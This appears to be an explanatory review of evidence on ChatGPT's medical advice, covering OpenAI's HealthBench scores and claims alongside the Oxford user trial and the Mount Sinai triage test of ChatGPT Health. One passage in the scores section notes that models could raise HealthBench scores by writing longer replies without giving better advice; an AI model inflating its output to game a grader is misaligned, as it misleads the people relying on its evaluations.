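# Independent evidence on the reliability of medical advice from ChatGPT and other chatbots

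## What OpenAI claims about ChatGPT's health answers

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to typed questions. Many of those questions are medical, such as what a lab result means, whether a pain can wait until morning, or whether a new drug is safe to take with a current one. No doctor reads the answer before the user does. OpenAI publishes measurements of how good the answers are. Researchers outside the company have run their own tests, which usually measure something rather different.

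In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide concerned healthcare, and that one in four of the service's 800 million regular users sent such a message each week. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which OpenAI published the same month, put the number at over 230 million people a week. The company repeated that figure on 18 June in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), then reported more than 300 million on 23 July in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include people asking about wellness and insurance as well as symptoms.

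Another often quoted figure, 40 million a day, is the number of people who bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT in general, not the number who use ChatGPT Health. That product was only just opening to a small group of early users when OpenAI published the figure.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT. Users could connect their medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, and the model could use that information in its answers. Access began with a waitlist, which people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not join. OpenAI said the product was designed to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

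That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with how people use a chatbot. Someone who asks whether chest pain needs an ambulance wants something close to a diagnosis. OpenAI also lists recognising when a user may need urgent care among the skills it measures and tries to improve, so it seems fair for outsiders to test that skill.

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a redesigned ChatGPT Health to logged-in adults in the US, including those on the free plan. Among people with early access, more than 70% of health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, so OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. Free users got answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users could choose GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company called its strongest model yet for health. On the launch page, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and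 advised users to check important information and discuss medical decisions with a healthcare provider. Tests of ChatGPT Health from early 2026 therefore evaluated an earlier design and earlier models.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's main measure of health answers is HealthBench, a benchmark it released in May 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule for comparing models. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the conference organiser HLTH (2025), HealthBench has 5,000 simulated conversations and 48,562 grading criteria from 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. That is about ten criteria per conversation.

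The scoring runs as follows.

1. The model under test receives a conversation between a user and a chatbot, which ends with a message from the user. It writes the next reply.
2. A physician has already written a rubric for that conversation, which is a list of criteria, each worth points. A criterion might be a fact that the reply should include or, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) noted, jargon that it should avoid. TechRound put the value of a criterion at up to 10 points, with penalties for replies that steer the user wrong.
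3. A second model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it.
4. The points for the criteria that the reply meets are added up and divided by the highest total available. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, on a scale of 0 to 100.

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes that he has had pressure in his chest for twenty minutes and asks which antacid works fastest. Two models reply.

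| Criterion (invented) | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | met | not met |
| Explains that the pain may come from his heart | +5 | not met | met |
| Asks about sweating, breathlessness and arm pain | +3 | not met | met |
| Answers his question about antacids | +2 | not met | met |
| Tells him to take an antacid and wait | −8 | not met | not met |
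| **Score** | **out of 20** | **10 (50%)** | **10 (50%)** |

Reply A is blunt but might save his life, whereas the thoughtful Reply B leaves him at home. If Reply B had also told him to take an antacid and wait, it would have lost 8 points and fallen to 10%. A good rubric can reduce this problem by giving more weight to advice to call an ambulance, but an average over thousands of conversations will still not show which points a model missed. A score of 50 means that the replies earned about half of the available points, not that half of the answers were wrong.

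OpenAI checked its grader against doctors, since using a model to grade answers sounds circular. *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, from The Decoder, reports that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. This makes it a reasonable substitute for a doctor grading from a checklist. Shah, who works on MedHELM, a separate set of medical tests for LLMs, told Fierce Healthcare that physician-written criteria were "a very good way to do such evaluations" and welcomed the open data (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

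### The scores

Early scores rose quickly, from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 59.8 for the later o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, according to a chart from OpenAI. The company has since changed the scoring, so those numbers are not comparable with newer ones. It made the change because longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so a model can raise its score by writing more without giving better advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a technical report from May, gives scores adjusted for length. On the main test, a reply loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter replies gain points at the same rate.

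The card covers the main test and three variants. HealthBench Hard consists of especially difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus keeps to criteria that at least two physicians validated, and HealthBench Professional covers the questions of clinicians. These are the adjusted scores for OpenAI's quick "Instant" models:

| Model | Main test | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
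| GPT-5.1 Instant | 49.6 | 21.6 | 95.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 50.6 | 23.3 | 94.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |

OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 Instant with its direct predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, and reports a gain of 5.5 points on Professional. The gain looks large because GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant, which GPT-5.5 Instant beats by only 0.8 points. On the Hard test, GPT-5.2 Instant did slightly better than GPT-5.5 Instant. The Consensus score has barely changed.

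Larger models do better. The leaderboard site LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 on HealthBench Professional in July 2026, also with the length adjustment. OpenAI has released newer models since then and still runs the benchmark on them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) both have a HealthBench section. But in July, people on the free plan were still getting answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, so its score is the relevant one for them.

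### The claims of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had brought free users a large improvement. The company rated the model about level with its best "Thinking" models, which take longer to answer, on a combined set of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional. Earlier scores on HealthBench Professional alone seem slightly at odds with this. The May system card gives GPT-5.5 Instant 38.4, whereas *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's, April) gives the standard GPT-5.4 48.1. Different settings, or the other tests in the combined set, may explain the gap.

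OpenAI also compared its model with doctors. It had physicians reply to a set of typical health conversations. They could take as long as they liked and look things up online, but could not use AI. A panel of other physicians then rated these replies alongside those of several models, judging accuracy, communication, completeness, how well each answer followed instructions, and how much it would help with a health decision. OpenAI reports that, across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. The panel also found fewer of certain failures in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for information that the answer depended on.

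This is decent evidence that the model writes good answers. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access, which made them a stronger comparison than doctors typing between appointments. But OpenAI chose the conversations, ran the comparison and published the result. It does not state whether the panel knew which answers came from a model, and even without labels a doctor may recognise a chatbot's style. The company has also used the judgments of more than 260 physicians to shape how ChatGPT responds, which makes physicians likely to approve of its answers.

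The panel judged only the text of the replies, a more basic limit that also applies to HealthBench. It did not observe whether worried users left out an important symptom, how carefully they read the reply, or whether they then went to hospital. Physicians who write replies to a fixed conversation also lose much of their usefulness, because they cannot examine the patient or keep asking questions as they would in a clinic. Better replies should help people, other things being equal, but only a study with real users can measure how much. An Oxford trial found that benchmark scores did not predict how well people did with the same chatbots.

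OpenAI's other June figure came from automated monitors that check ChatGPT's health responses in live use for possible factual errors. The share of responses with at least one flag had fallen by 71% in two months. Some of those errors would be hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. This measure is useful because it covers a very large number of questions that people really ask.

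The announcement does not include a starting rate. A 71% fall would leave 2.9% of responses flagged (about one in 34) if the monitors had flagged 10% before, but 0.29% (about one in 345) if they had flagged 1%. A flag is also only a suspicion. The monitors will miss some errors and flag some correct statements, and OpenAI gives no figures for either.

The system card reports improvements in factual accuracy on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI picked those questions because models tend to fail on them, and it cautions that the results do not show how often errors occur in everyday use. The evidence therefore supports a claim that errors became less common between spring and June 2026, but not an estimate of how common they still were.

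### The claims of November 2026

OpenAI's announcement of 16 November 2026, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, concerns clinicians and the organisations that employ them, not the public. It mainly describes software agents that operate a hospital's existing record system by clicking and typing. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, described the test behind the headline numbers, for which physicians designed simulated tasks like those that accumulate in a doctor's electronic inbox. In one, the model GPT-6 Astra had to read notes on a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight, then draft ibuprofen dosing instructions for the caregiver. Reviewers rated 99% of the model's actions clinically safe across 325 tasks. In 93% of 646 assessments, physicians called the work very or extremely helpful.

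Those are good results for a hard job, but 325 tasks is a small sample for a claim about safety. One percent of 325 is about three failures, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 40. The larger problem is applying the figure to people at home. In the fracture task, a clinician had to approve the instructions before they were sent and the chart note before it was signed, a check that someone asking ChatGPT about their own child doesn't have.

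The same goes for an April 2026 claim about ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical staff. Before its launch, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Becker's. Doctors know which details to supply and have a fair chance of spotting a bad answer.

### The terms of the independent studies

Outside researchers have mostly studied whether the advice sends the patient to the right place, a narrower question than OpenAI's panels asked. Many of their studies use vignettes, short written descriptions of invented patients, to test people or programs under equal conditions. The task is usually triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The chosen course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, is called the disposition. Researchers compare it with a reference answer,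 often called the gold standard, that the study's doctors agreed to count as correct.

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the reference answer, which can leave someone with a heart attack at home. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care, which can fill an emergency department with people who needed a pharmacist. A single accuracy figure that combines the two doesn't show how often each error occurs. Vignettes are also limited because they describe invented patients rather than real people typing into a phone. OpenAI has made a similar objection to a test of ChatGPT Health by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York.

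## The Oxford trial of people using chatbots to judge symptoms

In most vignette studies, researchers paste the description of the patient straight into the chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public use the chatbot instead. Participants read about an illness, chose what to tell the chatbot, and then chose what to do. The trial was randomized and had a group without a chatbot, so it can show whether the chatbot helped. *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026, but the Oxford team collected the data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, so the models were old by then.

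### How the trial worked

The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), without knowing which. The fourth group, the controls, could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant worked through up to two of ten vignettes, and the team stopped at 600 responses per group.

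The researchers connected their own chat window to GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for programmers, so they tested the OpenAI model that the public was most likely using in 2024, but not the ChatGPT app.

The vignettes covered a brain haemorrhage, a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia, gallstones, kidney stone pain, ulcerative colitis, anaemia, tinnitus, hay fever and a common cold. Each included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. They then had to choose the service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also had to name all the medical conditions behind that choice.

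Seven doctors set the reference answers. Three of them wrote the vignettes and revised each one until all three agreed on a single best disposition. The other four, who did not know the intended answers, read the finished vignettes and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Any condition on any of the four lists counted as relevant, and a participant needed to name only one. A participant's disposition counted as correct only if it exactly matched the one the first three doctors had chosen.

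This makes the condition score fairly generous and the disposition score strict. Someone who chose the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance got the same zero as someone who chose to stay at home. The four outside doctors supplied only conditions, so the disposition answers depend on the agreement of the three doctors who wrote the cases. Another doctor might defend some of the "wrong" choices. Making people pick from fixed options can also change a triage score, which is an issue in the dispute over ChatGPT Health too.

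### Chatbot users against the control group

Bean and colleagues write in their abstract that chatbot users were "no better than the control group" at either task. This is accurate, but chatbot users were clearly worse at identifying conditions. The control group scored 47%, while no chatbot group scored above 34.5%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

The paper reports the difference as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Controls had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Controls gave 47 right answers for every 53 wrong ones, so their odds were about 0.89 and the chatbot users' odds were about 0.50, or one right answer in three. Controls therefore succeeded about 40% more often, not 76%. They were also 1.57 times as likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions on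 the doctors' lists.

The groups did not differ in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of responses matched the reference answer, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgently care was needed. GPT-4o users leaned slightly towards more urgent care than controls did, but the researchers did not count the difference as significant.

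On the project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people "are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The trial supports that for naming a condition, but chatbot users and the control group did about equally poorly at deciding where to go for care, which matters more to someone with a bleed on the brain.

Participants don't seem to have noticed the problem. Bean and colleagues report that GPT-4o users were about as confident in their choice of care as controls were, and more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot has helped.

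### How a correct diagnosis got lost

The researchers also gave each model the whole vignette and asked it the same two questions. The models did much better without a user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant condition** | | | | |
| Model given the whole vignette | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
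| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| **Correct disposition** | | | | |
| Model given the whole vignette | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| User's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

For GPT-4o, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by 29 percentage points when a user, rather than the researchers, described the illness. It fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. The second figure is a minimum because the paper's text gives only an upper limit for users' final answers, which applies to all three chatbots.

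The first loss came largely from missing information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the user's first message described only part of the problem. Seven of those users added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user with the gallstones vignette left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, details that would have pointed to gallstones and that a doctor would have asked about.

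The second loss came from how the models presented their suggestions. They offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users' own judgment added very little.

In the best-known example, two people described the brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reported that the first had written "worst headache ever" and the second only "terrible". More importantly, only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, as Bean and colleagues note beside the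 transcripts. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so it was right for the advice to reflect it. But the second message was alarming enough without it, and a doctor would want to know how the headache began before telling anyone to lie down.

The models caused some of the errors. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a side issue, such as a trip to Saudi Arabia. One chatbot recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line to a user in the UK. Users sometimes made the chatbot's task harder by asking narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one withheld information to test the chatbot. But a Llama 3 user with the kidney stone vignette noticed that the model had misread the symptoms and steered it to the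 right answer.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the comparison with the model "alone" was somewhat misleading, because people with experience of LLMs had probably written those queries. Her criticism is reasonable, since the model alone received a complete account that doctors had written, which no patient could supply. The scoring also favours long lists, because one correct condition was enough, and a model that answers directly may well name more conditions than the average of 1.33 that users named. The 94.7% figure is better read as a ceiling than as what GPT-4o would achieve with a slightly more careful user. These problems don't affect the comparison between chatbot users and controls, because both groups answered the same questions under the same rules.

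### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers rarely test a medical chatbot on hundreds of people, because exam questions and simulated users are much cheaper. The Oxford team checked whether either of these cheaper tests would have predicted the results of its trial.

The study took its exam questions from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in the vignettes and compared each model's score on a topic with how well its users did on the matching vignette. The models mostly passed, with scores above 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to their users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

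But the check covered only ten topics per model, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. Tinnitus had six exam questions and brain haemorrhage ten. MedQA is also an old style of test. The team did not check HealthBench, whose simulated conversations might predict people's results better.

The researchers tested the three chatbots with simulated patients, which seem closer to real use. They had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, using details from a vignette, and consult each chatbot, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, doing much better than the real participants on both measures.

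The simulated patients were also poor at predicting which vignettes people would struggle with. If they had predicted this perfectly, a 10-point difference between two vignettes in the simulation would have meant a 10-point difference among people, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for disposition, with wide margins of error, and about zero for conditions. The simulated patients were too consistent as well. For disposition, all ten were right or all ten were wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette.

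The same bias appears outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 LLMs that imitated users. The imitations were too cooperative and less ambiguous than real users, which made the systems tested look more successful than they were with people. Tests with simulated patients who clearly report every symptom miss one of the main problems found in the Oxford trial.

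### Objections to the trial

The participants were not ill. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and suggest moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in these. That order is sensible, but pretending may have hurt the chatbot groups more than the controls. Participants earned £2.25 and had little reason to type a long message. A short query in a search engine can lead to an NHS page with a full list of symptoms, whereas a chatbot depends more on what the user tells it. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts and wants an answer. But real patients may also be frightened or confused, and they don't have a written summary of their symptoms. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

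The trial also used only ten vignettes. The researchers chose common conditions and accept that results might differ for rare ones or unusual symptoms. The 600 responses per group give a good estimate of how people handle these ten cases, but the narrow confidence interval doesn't apply to other cases. The control group could use a free and well-known national health website, which people in many countries lack. A control group today would also be different, because AI summaries in search results were still uncommon in autumn 2024. Many people who "just searched" in 2026 would be reading a language model's answer.

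The age of the models is the most serious limitation for anyone deciding whether to use ChatGPT now. The authors expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using those models would do better too. The team told Reuters that it planned similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time. No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by early December 2026.

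*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether newer models collect enough information before they give advice. On 28 July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested OpenAI's "chat-latest" model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four invented patients. Each patient opened with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" from someone whose later messages pointed to a blood clot. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

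Eight of the 12 replies also asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, and when the opening message was "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warning signs. But a patient with a harmless-sounding complaint could read the advice about rest and painkillers and close the chat. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the 12 replies began with self-care advice, which suggests that the problem of missing information may be fairly simple to fix. The researchers ran each conversation only once and had no human participants, so the test shows that the problem can occur but does not measure how often.

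### Later studies with human participants

Google has tested that fix on a large scale. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda, Yousif and colleagues at the company invited US Fitbit users to discuss their own symptoms with a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0 Flash (*SymptomAI*, 2026). They randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses.

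A chatbot's answer counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider. The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one. The two that followed standard medical questions together reached 77.51%, compared with 72.07% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. These results fit the Oxford transcripts well. They also come from people with real symptoms, which weakens the objection that information was missing only because participants were play-acting.

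Breda and colleagues also report that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors, but the doctors had to work from the chatbot's transcripts and could not ask their own questions. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis. More importantly, all five groups used a chatbot, and the study scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. It therefore addresses the first loss in the Oxford trial but not the second, since a user can still pick the wrong answer from a list of five that contains the right one.

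Another approach is to train the user. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. The researchers, mainly from Chinese universities and medical institutes, designed the chatbot with patients and health workers and built it on GPT-4o mini. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, but half first had access to short lessons on how to start and steer a consultation.

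Blinded assessors scored each conversation for the person's awareness of their own health needs. The group with lessons averaged 2.95 out of 5 and the other group 2.34. Participants' ratings of their own awareness were about the same in both groups and well above the assessors' scores. The lessons evidently helped people use the chatbot, but the trial cannot show whether the chatbot helped them, because it had no group with ordinary care. The researchers say such a group was impractical because doctors were too scarce and too reluctant to record their consultations. They instead compared the chatbot with 110 recorded clinic conversations, but these came from other patients. The trial also did not measure whether people chose the right level of care.

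In a smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had 100 patients talk to AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, before urgent appointments at a Boston practice between April and November 2025. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran the study together. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and the doctors watching the chats live never had to stop one.

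The result is impressive for a system that interviews patients, but staff had already screened out emergencies and there was no control group. The treating doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, so the final diagnosis was not fully independent of it. Every patient went on to see a doctor, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide whether they needed one.

One later experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (July 2026), did include people without a chatbot. It randomized patients' access to a chatbot and tracked what their doctors did. Access led doctors to prescribe less of the medicines under study and order more tests. The researchers could not tell whether patients were better off, because some of the prescriptions doctors did not write may have been appropriate and some of the extra tests unnecessary.

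## The test of ChatGPT Health on emergencies and the dispute over it

The Oxford team tested 2024 models in its own chat window, but researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital group tested ChatGPT Health itself, starting two days after OpenAI announced it. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026 as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues. Most news coverage led with the study's finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than they required.

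### How the Mount Sinai test worked

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added findings such as laboratory values, heart rate and examination results. The researchers then made 16 variations of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport, and whether the patient reported that a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

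Researchers pasted each variation into a new conversation, which gave 960 responses. They did this between 9 and 11 January 2026, when ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini in its "thinking" mode, according to the study log. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words and choose one of four letters:

- A: monitoring at home
- B: a doctor's appointment within weeks
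- C: a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours
- D: the emergency room, immediately

ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

Three physicians on the team set the reference answers from published guidelines, and their independent judgments agreed closely. They chose a single urgency level for 30 vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30. The headline results cover only the vignettes with a single answer. The vignettes on appendicitis and a bleeding stomach each had two accepted answers, one of which was to see a doctor within 48 hours.

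### What ChatGPT Health got right and wrong

| Reference answer | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 35% and 48% in the paper's abstract are shares of correct answers, although some press reports took them for error rates. Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* wrongly reported that ChatGPT Health sent 64% of people without an urgent problem to the emergency room. It typically told them to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home. But it did send patients to the emergency room unnecessarily in 35 of the 160 responses where a doctor's visit within 48 hours would have been enough.

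Much of the over-triage came from missing measurements. In cases where the reference answer was home care, ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 95.3% of responses when the message gave only symptoms, and in 34.4% when it included test results. Some of this caution is easy to defend. The reference answer for a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding was to monitor it at home, and 31 of 32 responses recommended more than that.

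The model's stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

### The reassuring remark, race and gender

The remark from a friend or relative mattered only in the vignettes with two acceptable answers. In those, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual recommendation in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which Futurism presented as "almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms". But in the raw counts, departures were four times as common with the remark. The odds ratio is higher because it compares responses to the same vignette.

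The changes went in both directions, with 21 of the 40 towards less urgent care. Of the 480 responses to these vignettes, 3 fell below the lower acceptable level. Among patients who clearly needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. The remark changed some borderline recommendations, but there is little sign that it made the advice unsafe.

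Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. In the same group of patients, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and white patients in 14.3%. The rates for women and men were also 17.0% and 14.3%. With only 35 errors, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that the result for race did not demonstrate equity.

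### Two illnesses behind the headline number

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses. The 64 came from four vignettes, which described two illnesses, each with and without measurements. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more on 27 January.

| Emergency | Under-triage with measurements | Under-triage without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
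| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| **Both (the headline figure)** | **18 of 32** | **15 of 32** | **33 of 64** |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (added later) | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient could exhale at only about 60% of their best rate, and the carbon dioxide in their blood was slightly high. The team read this combination as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, often because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

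Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health gave worse advice about a 23-year-old patient with this condition when it had blood results as well as symptoms. It recommended the emergency room every time when it had only the symptoms, but with the blood results it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 5 of 16 responses. It called the condition "early or mild" in one response and treated normal values as reassuring in others. The error is worrying because the product invites users to connect their medical records.

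In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but struggled when there was an "element of time". This explanation is plausible because an asthma attack can worsen over several hours, whereas a stroke is an emergency from the start. But two illnesses are too few to establish a pattern, and ChatGPT Health handled one of them correctly in 27 of 32 responses.

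One of the journal's reviewers made much the same objection in the *Peer Review File*, which the journal published with the paper. The reviewer pointed out that asthma accounted for most of the errors and that the added emergencies made ChatGPT Health look better than the original result had. The reviewer also argued that 960 responses did not amount to 960 tests, because the variations barely changed the outcome. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed on both points and added to the paper that nobody had yet tested whether the problem extended to other acute illnesses.

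Across all six emergencies, 33 of 192 responses (17%) were wrong. That rate is no better an estimate for emergencies in general, because it also depends on which illnesses the researchers chose.

### The suicide-crisis banner

ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner below an answer, with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In the original test, the banner appeared with all 16 responses to a patient with suicidal thoughts when the message gave only symptoms. It appeared with none when the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on whether the patient needed a crisis line.

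At a reviewer's request, the team extended this part of the test to seven scenarios, again each with and without measurements, making 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14, and in 41 of 224 responses.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Nadkarni calling the alert banners "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts don't really support that, though they do show that the banner appeared erratically, which is still a flaw in a safeguard. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had identified a method of suicide, 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to the patient whose thoughts were passive. All 16 in the highest-risk group came from a single vignette. In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves reported no systematic relationship between the banner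 and severity.

The written advice was not necessarily bad when the banner was missing. In the main test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in only 1 of 64 responses to the two psychiatric scenarios with a single reference answer, but neither scenario was an emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the written advice in psychiatric emergencies.

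### OpenAI's reply and the objection to the format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. OpenAI also told Pulse that it welcomed independent research and continuously updated the model (*ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*).

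The objection has some merit, since few people who ask about an asthma attack would tell the chatbot to choose from four lettered answers. But these replies included no data on how ChatGPT Health handles real emergencies, which OpenAI is much better placed to study than anyone outside the company.

The journal's reviewers had raised the same issue before publication. One said real users would write longer and messier messages, and people in a true emergency would probably call an ambulance instead. Another suggested letting the model answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four levels, because it might hedge if it did not have to choose a letter.

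Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they made the scoring reproducible, but listed the format as a limitation and had not tried any other wording. They also argued that their tidy vignettes were a best case for ChatGPT Health, so real users would probably get worse results. The Oxford trial partly supports this, as its participants often left out important symptoms. But the ketoacidosis results suggest the opposite, because ChatGPT Health did better with less information. The prompt also ruled out follow-up questions, which might have recovered missing details.

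### The same vignettes in four formats

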